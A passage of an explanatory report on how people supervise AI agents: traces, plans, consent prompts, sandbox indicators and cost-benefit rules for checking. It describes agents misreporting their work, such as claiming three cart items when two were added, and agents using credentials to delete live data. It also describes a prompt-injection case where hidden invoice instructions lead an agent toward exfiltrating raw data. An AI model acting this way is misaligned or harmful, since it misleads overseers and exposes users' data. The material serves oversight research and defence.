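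Agent designers can compensate for a safeguard too. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a position paper, warns that when actions are easy to undo, designers may let an agent act on a less certain reading of the user's request so that it asks fewer questions. The agent then guesses wrong more often, so the probability of a harmful mistake, p, rises while the average loss, L, falls. If undo cuts the average loss to a fifth and the agent makes three times as many harmful mistakes, expected harm still falls by 40%. If it makes six times as many, expected harm rises by 20%. The paper proposes that every rollback should count against an agent's record, much as aviation programmes record near misses. It doesn't measure how often designers lower their standards in this way.

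### Checking everything anyway

Users can also make the opposite mistake and check too much despite a sound safeguard. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each request. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 12% closely supervised agents even when testing code, one of the activities where respondents gave agents the most freedom. In Yan's experiment, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to them. Some of these people may have had good reasons to check, such as confidential data in the project, so the figures may overstate how many people made this mistake.

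Suppose the shop developer runs a job on a disposable copy of her project, with no passwords and no network, and this setup prevents 99% of the harm an action could do. If one action in 100 is harmful and would otherwise take eight hours to repair, reading all 100 actions still takes her 17 minutes but saves less than two and a half minutes of repair. The reading is also tiring. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

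Her doubts may still be reasonable, because she can't see c. But she could take a minute or two to ask the agent to write a file outside the project and connect to a forbidden address, and she would learn more about the boundary that way than by watching it run a hundred harmless commands. If both attempts fail, she can stop reading the file searches and use that time to check whether the new report counts refunds.

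## Interfaces that help people check an agent's work

When the shop developer checks the report, she has to rely on what the program around the agent shows her, which may be a list of the agent's steps, a plan she approved an hour earlier, a permission prompt or a closing summary. Designers have tried to improve all of these, and people often like the results because they finish sooner and feel surer of their decisions. But a display can save time by leaving out evidence of a mistake, and users who feel sure too early stop looking for mistakes.

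A better display should make people more accurate at both rejecting bad work and accepting good work. People's confidence is useful when they feel surer of their right decisions than of their wrong ones, because they can then recheck the decisions they doubt.

### Records of the agent's steps

Most agents leave a trace, a running record of their steps that often includes reasons, summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces run at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser.

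In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once and could step in at any time. The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held two.

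Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and some noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from interviews with 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but most described its trace as illegible.

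For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built three shorter displays by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a short text with underlined passages that opened the supporting screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. Participants imagined returning to a finished job and judged whether its answer was right.

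Participants caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the short text and 15 with the specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides the process. People took nearly nine minutes per answer with the specification, compared with six and a half with the other displays. Each display had its own set of questions, so easier questions may explain some of the difference.

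In the third study, which was a fairer test, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace, so clicking a requirement opened the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Standard trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
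| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display didn't help anyone catch an additional error, based on counts calculated from the study's percentages and averages. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the standard trace.

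The new display also made people's confidence less informative. With the standard trace, participants were much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so unease was a good reason to look again. With the new display, they were about equally sure in both cases. Participants who missed silent defects in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were similarly confident.

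With only 12 participants, the study could not measure any of these differences precisely. The 95% range for the gain in speed includes no gain, and the range for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. Participants could also open a browser and redo the task, and many did, which may have evened out their accuracy across the two displays. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had placed the ticks according to the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got one.

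The list of assumptions may be the most useful part of the specification. Participants praised it, and two in the second study used it to find errors. A checklist for the developer's sales report might tick off "loads in under a minute" and "passes all tests", and she would learn nothing about refunds. If the agent listed "counts completed sales only" as an assumption, she would see the problem at once.

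Pu and colleagues tested a related idea with 16 people, who built a web application or made a video with an agent. A panel beside the main conversation highlighted decisions the agent was making as it worked. Participants noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. But their mental workload rose, partly because they had to work out how the panel's suggestions related to the agent's progress. The reported benefits concern attention and involvement, so the study doesn't show whether people caught more mistakes.

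### Plans and what follows them

Many agents can present a plan for approval before they start, and a plan is much shorter than a trace. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge an agent better when they take part in its planning, its execution or both. The analysis covers 248 people, who supervised an agent through six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some neither.

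Three of the agent's six plans were sound and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan, and a judgement counted as correct if they trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Each of the four groups judged about half the plans correctly, which is what they would have scored by trusting all six without reading them. Depending on the task and group, participants were right about sound plans in 75% to 97% of cases but about flawed plans in only 3% to 27%, because they trusted most plans of either kind.

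People who edited the agent's plans improved a flawed one for exchanging currency, which had put two transactions in one step although the agent could take only one action per step. But they made the three sound plans slightly worse. Taking part also increased people's workload and lowered their confidence without making their judgements more accurate.

A sound plan often led to a wrong result. The agent started from a top-rated plan in 717 cases and failed in 235 of them. In 48.9% of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, and in 48.5% it failed to produce a valid action at some step. The clearest example is the trip to Japan, where the agent's plan earned the highest rating, 5 out of 5. When the agent ran without supervision, it usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only 6% of the trips came out right. Only 37% of the participants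 in that group correctly judged whether to trust the outcome. When people could correct each action, about 23% of the trips came out right.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, and current models would fail far less often. They can still make mistakes when carrying out a sound plan, because a plan describes each step in general terms and the agent has to fill in the details later. The shop developer might approve a plan to "add up each day's orders once instead of recalculating them for every customer, then run the tests". That plan is sound, but the agent could still write a query that leaves out refunds. The plan also can't cover what the agent will do if a login fails halfway through.

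Reviewing a plan before approving it lets users check the agent's aim and scope, and stop a job that would have solved the wrong problem. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see. Users have to check the execution separately, by looking at what the agent changed and whether the result is right.

### Approval screens that show consequences

A permission prompt concerns execution, but it usually shows only one step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt designed for cases where that step looks harmless but earlier steps make it dangerous.

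In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file name is ordinary. An attentive user could still approve the request, because the evidence that the file contains forbidden data is several steps earlier in the agent's work.

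The researchers' prompt, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, puts the user's original restriction at the top, in her own words. Below it are the exact file, recipient and tool, beside a short history of how the agent made the file. Just above the buttons is a statement that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement. The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so she still has to compare it with her restriction.

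The information comes from a separate monitor, not from the agent's account of its work. The monitor records each action and tracks where files come from. If the agent writes a new file after reading others, the new file inherits all their histories, so renaming or reformatting the invoice rows doesn't hide their origin.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, which gave 960 decisions in all.

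| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence put together | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

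Giving people more evidence produced most of the improvement. Also putting the consequence together for them reduced unsafe approvals from 39 of 120 to 29 of 120, but this further reduction is statistically uncertain. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

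Participants also understood the requests somewhat better with the assembled statement, decided about five seconds faster than with the log, and had confidence that matched their accuracy more closely. The last result is the opposite of the Microsoft study's finding for its linked specification, though both studies had small samples. The assembled statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each format, perhaps because one sentence can't explain how data passed through several files.

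Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and people behaved as they did in the study, the assembled prompt would add about four and three-quarter hours of reading per 1,000 requests compared with the short description, and a user would catch only 0.3 more dangerous requests. That is about 15 hours for each additional catch. She would also refuse around 59 more harmless requests per 1,000, and she would probably become habituated to the prompts. The design makes sense only for the few actions that can do serious harm, such as sending customer data out of the company.

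The experiment also assumed that the statements on the screen were true. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. A user who sees a reassuring but wrong statement may be worse off than one who sees only a log. The researchers acknowledge this and propose an experiment in which some statements are deliberately wrong.

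Hossain and colleagues also tried letting the monitor block actions without asking the user. In 120 runs with malicious instructions, one small openly available agent carried out an unauthorised action in 52 runs without the block and 6 with it. Harmless jobs completed fell from 104 to 100 of 120. But when the monitor received only part of the record, harmless completions dropped to 76.7%, because it also blocked actions it couldn't assess. They suggest sending those undecided cases to the user and stating which evidence is missing. The user would then have far fewer prompts to read and could focus on the cases the monitor can't decide.

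### Explanations and stated confidence

An agent usually finishes by explaining what it did and why. Research on simpler AI systems suggests that explanations often persuade people without helping them judge whether the AI is right.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), about 100 people per group judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and a confidence score were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. When the researchers also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, accuracy was 88%. The pattern was similar for book reviews and law school admission test questions. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

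*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. The researchers varied the pay and how difficult the maze and the explanation were, and all three affected how often people accepted wrong answers. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), the explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the maze alone.

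The shop developer faces the same calculation. Suppose the agent's report has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong report would take her eight hours to put right. A check that always finds the error is worth at most 24 minutes of her time (0.05 × 8 hours). If the only way to check is to work through the new query for 40 minutes, she is better off accepting the report, whatever explanation the agent gives.

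An explanation can affect her decision by making the report quicker to check or by changing how likely she thinks it is to be right. If the agent writes a fluent paragraph claiming that the new query handles refunds correctly, the check still takes 40 minutes, but her estimate of the chance that the report is wrong may fall from 5% to 1%, whether or not the claim is true. She will then accept both right and wrong reports more readily. If the agent instead gives her a test order with a matching refund and the total she should expect, she can run it in three minutes, which is well worth her time, and she doesn't have to believe anything the agent says about its own work.

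Language models make the problem worse because they write fluently. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that their explanations don't necessarily reflect how they reached an answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises research in which such explanations generally led people to rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on incorrect ones. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that few people open the sources. A link saves the user little effort if they then have to read a long document.

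Telling users how certain an AI is can help, as the beer-review study showed, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's scores to match how often it was right. Agents judge their own work less reliably, as tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed. If the developer's agent reported 90% confidence in every job, the number wouldn't help her decide which jobs to check.

The way a program presents uncertainty also affects how people check its work. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people made decisions with the help of a language model. Marking the uncertainty of individual words or word fragments made them agree with the AI more often but no better at detecting errors. Marking the uncertainty of the relations stated in an answer made them click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking. By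 contrast, some earlier work summarised in *PaperTrail* found that word-level markings reduced overreliance, but those markings slowed people down and didn't reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Forcing people to think first

A designer can stop users from accepting an answer immediately, instead of giving them more information. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this approach to fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. An AI system can similarly delay its answer or ask the user to commit to her own answer first.

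The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which analyzed data from 199 people. They looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who saw an ordinary explanation followed the suggestion 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. People whose interface forced them to think first followed the suggestion 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time.

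But people without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forced reflection undid only part of the damage from bad advice. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, the forced group and the explanation group were about equally accurate, at 57% and 56%, so the forced group must have lost some of the benefit of good advice. Both groups did better than people without AI, who got 42%.

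*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites this experiment as one that reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance, and describes later work on other ways to calibrate reliance the same way. In another study, cited in *AI Watchdog*, 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

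People may also reject the designs that help them. Participants in *To Trust or to Think* found the forced designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse on questions where the AI was wrong. A company that picked its interface by customer ratings could therefore end up with one where users miss more errors.

For the shop developer, a small amount of forced reflection might be enough. Before showing her the report, the program could ask what total she expects for a day on which a customer returned an order. Working that out would take her a minute or two and give her a figure to compare with the agent's. This would help only if the mistake affected that day's total.

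### Showing the state of the sandbox

These displays cover the agent's work, but the sandbox around it can also fail without any visible sign. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems and found that many show users that the agent is working in a sandbox. Few show what the researchers call the sandbox's health, such as how old it is and whether any evidence suggests that the agent's activity has leaked out. They propose that regulators require this information and prioritize it because companies have little commercial reason to provide it voluntarily.

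Claude Code shows a warning when it carries on without its sandbox, but a user returning from lunch could miss it. A permanent display would be hard to overlook.

But an indicator shows only what its designers thought to measure, and Feng and colleagues warn that poor measures may convince users that a broken sandbox is working. A light that is green whenever the sandbox program is running would stay green after the developer exempted Docker, or if she had mistakenly left the company's live servers on the list of permitted addresses. It might also have been green throughout Anthropic's hacking tests, where the fault was an internet connection that nobody knew was open.

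A green light of this sort is weak evidence. If 2% of sandboxes have a serious gap and the light turns red for only 30% of those, a green light lowers the chance of a gap from 2% to about 1.4%. If the developer instead has the agent try to cross the boundary, and this test finds nine gaps in ten, a failed attempt lowers the chance from 2% to about 0.2%. If she skips the test because the light is green, she is about seven times as likely to be working with a gap she doesn't know about, even though the light is accurate about what it checks.

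A more useful display would show facts she can check, such as which folders and addresses the agent can reach, which commands run outside the sandbox, which passwords it can read, and when and how someone last tested the boundary. It could also list the attempts the sandbox has blocked. She might notice the order database among the reachable servers, which a green light would not have prompted her to look for.

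Feng and colleagues propose the idea without testing it on users. They also leave open which measures to use and how to test a sandbox's strength without risking the escape it is supposed to prevent. An experiment would have to include some sandboxes with hidden gaps and compare how many people find the gaps with and without the display. If it only asked people whether they felt safer, a display that wrongly showed a sandbox as secure could score well.

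## Matching reliance to the task

The shop developer doesn't have time to test the sandbox, read the agent's changes and work out what a refund should do to the day's total for every action. A short calculation can help her choose which of these to do.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

p × d × L > the cost of the check

As in the expected-harm formula, p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance of catching the harm in time, and L is the loss if it isn't caught in time. The left side is the average loss the check prevents.

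Suppose an action has a 0.5% chance of doing harm that would cost $2,000 to put right, so it costs $10 on average each time the agent takes it. A careful check that catches half of the harm is worth $5. A check that catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, is worth $1.36. If the developer can undo the action, and a mistake then costs only $100, both checks lose almost all of their value:

| | Mistake costs $2,000 | Undo cuts the cost to $100 |
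|---|---|---|
| Careful check (catches 50%) | $5.00 | $0.25 |
| Habitual check (catches 13.6%) | $1.36 | $0.07 |

If each check takes three minutes of her time at $60 an hour, it costs $3, and only the careful check of the action she can't undo is worth making. She should save her attention for irreversible actions and make as many actions reversible as she can.

Checks take attention as well as time. For the $2,000 action, the decline Anthropic saw in its testers over long sessions would cut the value of a prompt from $1.70 to 50 cents. Checks also sometimes stop harmless actions. If the careful check wrongly refuses one harmless action in ten, and each refusal wastes $5 of work, its value falls from $5 to about $4.50.

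Improving a check usually helps more than repeating it. Five independent checks that each catch 13.6% would together catch 52%, about the same as one careful check, but at three minutes per check they would take five times as long. Real checks are also rarely independent. Most commands that got past Anthropic's automated reviewer, for example, also got past the testers. Cursor, the company behind the coding editor, used repetition to find unclear instructions for its own automated reviewer. In testing, it ran the same case several times, and if the results were split, such as six allowed and four blocked, it usually tightened the instructions.

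Automatic checks that take little compute can run on almost everything. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes checking each command before it takes effect, for instance to confirm that it is well formed and that the program it calls accepts each option. These checks can stop errors that tests and human reviewers would miss because the command appears to succeed. They are meant for honest mistakes, and containing a malicious agent would still require a sandbox.

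Sometimes the best choice is not to let the agent act at all. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which studies agents that act on stored information, proves that when the possible loss is large enough, no result from an imperfect check can justify acting, so the check isn't worth running. If the careful check finds nothing wrong with the developer's action, the chance of harm falls only from 0.5% to about 0.25%. If doing the job by hand costs $50, she should do it by hand whenever a mistake would cost more than about $20,000, because 0.25% of $20,000 is $50.

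### Which actions deserve attention

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions by how far someone can reverse them and suggest how much freedom to allow for each class:

| What recovery would take | Suggested freedom |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone |
| Restoring the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the user |
| A further step with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget agreed beforehand |
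| Other people's help, or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Recovery is impossible, as with leaked data | Never act alone |

They then applied several approval policies to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted the actions each policy would have stopped. The runs included 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action.

| Policy | Prompts in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions stopped |
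|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions only | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask about every action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Ask by reversibility, taking account of what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

Asking only about the worst-looking actions would have avoided many prompts but missed most of the attacks. The last policy did better because, once the agent had read any data, it treated every action that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination was on an approved list. It caught the 11 extra attacks only because it counted visiting a web page as a possible leak. The replay shows which actions would have triggered a prompt, but nobody answered the prompts, so it doesn't show how much harm people would have prevented.

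Some developers already sort their work similarly. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who uses the automated reviewer for most work but verifies each action himself when the agent touches live infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against "how catastrophic" a mistake would be. A manager at Garner Health has set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. Both men reserve their attention for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, and they contain no measurements of harm.

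### Where the rule fails

The developer doesn't know p, but she can still use the rule by working out how large p would have to be for the check to be worth its cost. For a $3 check that catches half of the harm, that threshold is 0.3% when a mistake costs $2,000 and 6% when it costs $100. Even if she can't tell whether p is 0.4% or 0.9%, she should check the action that could cost $2,000, because both values are above 0.3%. This doesn't help much with prompt injection, because an attacker chooses when to strike, so a long period without attacks is little evidence about the next day.

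The average loss also doesn't show whether a single loss would be ruinous. A 1% chance of losing $2,000 and a 0.01% chance of losing $200,000 both cost $20 on average, but the larger loss might close the shop. Someone who can't survive a loss should prevent it outright if she can, even when prevention costs more than the average loss.

The developer should count a loss to her customers in L as fully as a loss to herself. Even if she does, her customers never agreed to let her weigh their privacy against three minutes of her time.

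The rule also treats each action separately, although one misunderstanding can spoil many actions. Suppose the agent makes the same change in 40 files, and a mistake would cost $50 per file. Under the rule, a careful check of one file is worth about 13 cents. But if any mistake would come from misreading the request, it would affect all 40 files, so checking the first one before the agent continues is worth $5.

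### Narrow access and separate systems

Removing access lowers p. Once the agent has no password for the order database and no connection to it, p for deleting orders by that route is close to zero, and she no longer needs to check for it. Nobody seems to have measured how much narrow access reduces harm in ordinary work. The case for it rests on engineering judgement, supported by incidents in which an agent used access it didn't need.

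Likewise, keeping test systems apart from live ones protects the live data only if the agent has no credential that reaches it, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Developers sometimes give an agent its own copy of the project's files, called a worktree, but Microsoft warns that this doesn't restrict commands, network access or access to other files.

Keeping an agent's access narrow takes ongoing work, which is worthwhile for a database the agent might reach every day but harder to justify for a one-off job on a disposable copy.

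### Checkpoints and undo

Undo works only if someone notices the mistake. Suppose the developer notices half of the mistakes in time to undo them for $100 each, and the others cost $2,000 each. The average loss is then $1,050, so a careful check is worth $2.63, almost as much as the $3 it costs. Undo is therefore a good safeguard against an obvious mistake, such as a deleted folder, but a poor one against a mistake that is hard to notice, such as a report that leaves out refunds.

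A way to undo an agent's work has to cover the kinds of changes the agent makes. Claude Code saves checkpoints that a user can return to, but Anthropic says they track only changes made with the agent's own editing tools. If the agent changes a file by running a command, rewinding doesn't restore it. The developer can still recover the file if they save the project in version control before the agent starts.

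Research on agents has mostly neglected ways to undo what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep memories over long periods, found that 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. Even fewer offered a way to undo an effect outside the agent, such as a payment or deletion.

For an action to count as fully restorable, Waghmare and Sufi require a complete record of the earlier state, permission to put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. They then tested several kinds of undo and found that they could destroy other people's work:

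- When someone had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in every test. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file alone when both had changed the same line.
- When the agent created a database table and someone then added a row, deleting the table returned the database to its original state and lost the row.
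- When a colleague had saved a change to the project's history after the agent, the usual command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's entry and kept the agent's.

These small tests targeted particular weaknesses, so they show that undo can fail but not how often. They also suggest that it is better to undo a mistake soon, before other people build on it.

People may also disagree about what counts as reversible. The researchers labelled 536 tools with help from AI. When one of them, also with AI help, rated 148 of the tools again, only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others were stricter. A user who relies on a tool's label should first test the undo on something unimportant.

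### How often to check during a long job

Checkpoints also let an agent redo only part of a job. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the average cost of a job with n steps, when someone checks after every k steps and sends the agent back to the last checkpoint if anything is wrong:

cost = (n/k) × (k + v) × (1 − e)^(−k)

An agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and a check takes as much work as v steps. Checking an n-step job every k steps divides it into n/k stretches. Each attempt at a stretch takes k steps plus a check and succeeds with probability (1 − e)^k, so each stretch takes 1/(1 − e)^k attempts on average.

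Suppose a job has 60 steps, each step has a 2% chance of error, and each check takes as much work as five steps. On average, the job takes the equivalent of 367 steps with a check after every step, 218 with one check at the end, and 108 with a check every 15 steps. These figures assume that checks catch every error, that errors are independent and that rolling back works perfectly, so the exact interval matters less than the finding that checking after every step and checking only at the end are both inefficient.

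Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested a similar idea with people. Their model schedules requests for confirmation based on the agent's chance of success at each step and the time people need to check and repair its work. Forty-eight participants supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds when participants checked at the scheduled points, compared with 265 seconds when they checked only at the end (a 13.5% reduction), and 81% of participants preferred the scheduled checks.

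Checks along the way saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Every task in the comparison contained a planted mistake, so the study overstates the saving for an agent that usually gets things right. The study also measured only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions may need a mandatory check however accurate the agent seems.

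### Widening autonomy one kind of task at a time

Clean runs lower the developer's estimate of p, and she can stop checking a kind of task once the estimate is too low for the check to be worth its cost. If she again starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, it takes 332 clean runs for her estimate to drop below 0.3%, the threshold for the action where a mistake costs $2,000. If undo cuts that cost to $100, the threshold rises to 6%, and she needs only 15 clean runs. Making an action reversible therefore limits the damage and also lets her stop checking sooner.

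She should keep a separate count for each kind of task. If the agent edits help pages several times a day, it could complete 15 clean runs within a week. If it changes the tax calculation twice a month, 332 runs would take almost 14 years, and its maker will have replaced the model many times by then. When a task is rare and mistakes are expensive, she can't wait for the agent's record to justify leaving its work unchecked, so she has to improve the check or reduce the loss a mistake would cause.

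Starting from complete ignorance underrates a good agent. Zhou and colleagues propose starting from published test results, then raising or lowering the estimate for each step as successes and failures come in. They didn't test this updating with participants, and nobody seems to have compared it with simpler ways of extending autonomy, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and judgement. A written record of successes and failures is better than an impression, since many of their participants considered the shopping task trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it.

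An agent needs a new trial after each model update, because the old model's record is only a weak guide to how the new one will behave. The developer could keep 20 past jobs with known answers, including one with a refund and one where the agent could misuse a colleague's password, and rerun them after each update. If the new model fails one job in ten, the trial has an 88% chance of showing at least one failure. If it fails one in a hundred, the chance is only 18%. The trial can reveal a bad regression, but passing it shouldn't be enough to give the new model all the freedom the old one had.

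### Learning from a user's past decisions

An agent could also ask fewer questions if it could predict the answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this for requests to share personal data. (This is a different team from the one that surveyed 203 developers.) They showed about 200 people made-up requests to an assistant, such as booking a flight or retrieving a tax filing, and asked whether the assistant could share each piece of data with the service involved. Participants could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that request only.

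The predictor was a language model that used some of a person's earlier answers, their attitudes to privacy and AI, and the likely answers of people who had made similar choices. It predicted the remaining answers with 85.1% accuracy. When it answered only the requests it was confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of them. A user with 100 requests would still have to answer about 74 herself, and the predictor would get one or two of the other 26 wrong.

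The predictor's 85.1% score is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that shared everything would have scored 69%, the proportion of test answers that were "always". Without any of the person's earlier answers, the predictor scored 66.9%, and adding their answers to one to four requests raised this by 10.8 points. The test also left out every one-time "yes" or "no", which made up more than half of all answers and probably included many of the doubtful cases. Overall, the predictor granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

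Accuracy here means agreement with the user, who may be wrong. When participants wrongly believed that a service needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues asked them about privacy at the start and warned them throughout to watch for unnecessary requests, so they were probably more alert than someone who answers dozens of prompts a day.

A system that learned from habituated users would copy their habits. If it imitated Anthropic's testers perfectly, it would score 100% for accuracy in matching their decisions and approve 86.4% of the dangerous commands. It would take almost no resources to run, so by the checking rule it would be better than no check. But it could do harm if it replaced a better check, or if the user took its approval as a second opinion when it only repeated her own earlier carelessness.

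A user's past choices are good evidence of her preferences, such as whether she minds an assistant seeing her calendar, because only she can say what they are. But whether a command will delete the order database is a matter of fact, and having approved fifty commands in a row doesn't make her an authority on it. A permission system could learn preferences from her choices and judge danger separately, with fixed limits that learning can't relax. It could also give more weight to refusals and to her answers to a short set of questions that she has time to consider. Nobody seems to have tested these remedies on users who have grown used to approving requests, and Wu and colleagues studied data sharing, not commands.

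### The developer's checks

The shop developer can now plan her checks for the sales report. The figures below are rough guesses, based on $60 an hour for her time. She has saved a copy of the project, so she can easily undo a bad edit.

| Action | p | L | Possible check | d | Worth | Cost | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the project's files | 0.01% | $100 | Read the request first | 50% | Under $0.01 | $0.20 | No |
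| Edit a project file | 1% | $10 | Read each edit as it happens | 50% | $0.05 | $1 | No |
| Add a new code library | 0.2% | $5,000 | Look up its name and publisher | 50% | $5 | $2 | Yes |
| Finish the report | 5% | $480 | Test an order with a matching refund | 90% | $21.60 | $3 | Yes |
| Release it to the live shop | 1% | $2,000 | Read all the changes, then release it herself | 50% | $10 | $5 | Yes |
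| Connect to the order database | Unknown | Could close the shop | None: remove the password and block the connection | | | | |

Her guesses don't have to be accurate. The refund test would be worth running as long as the report had at least a 0.7% chance of being wrong, about a seventh of her estimate. Reading all the changes before release depends more on her guess, because it isn't worth doing if p is below 0.5%, half of what she guessed. But a mistake there would also affect customers, which is a reason to keep the check even if p is lower.

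Only the library check could come up while she is at lunch, and she can avoid it by limiting the agent to libraries the project already uses. She can do the other two checks in about eight minutes when she gets back.
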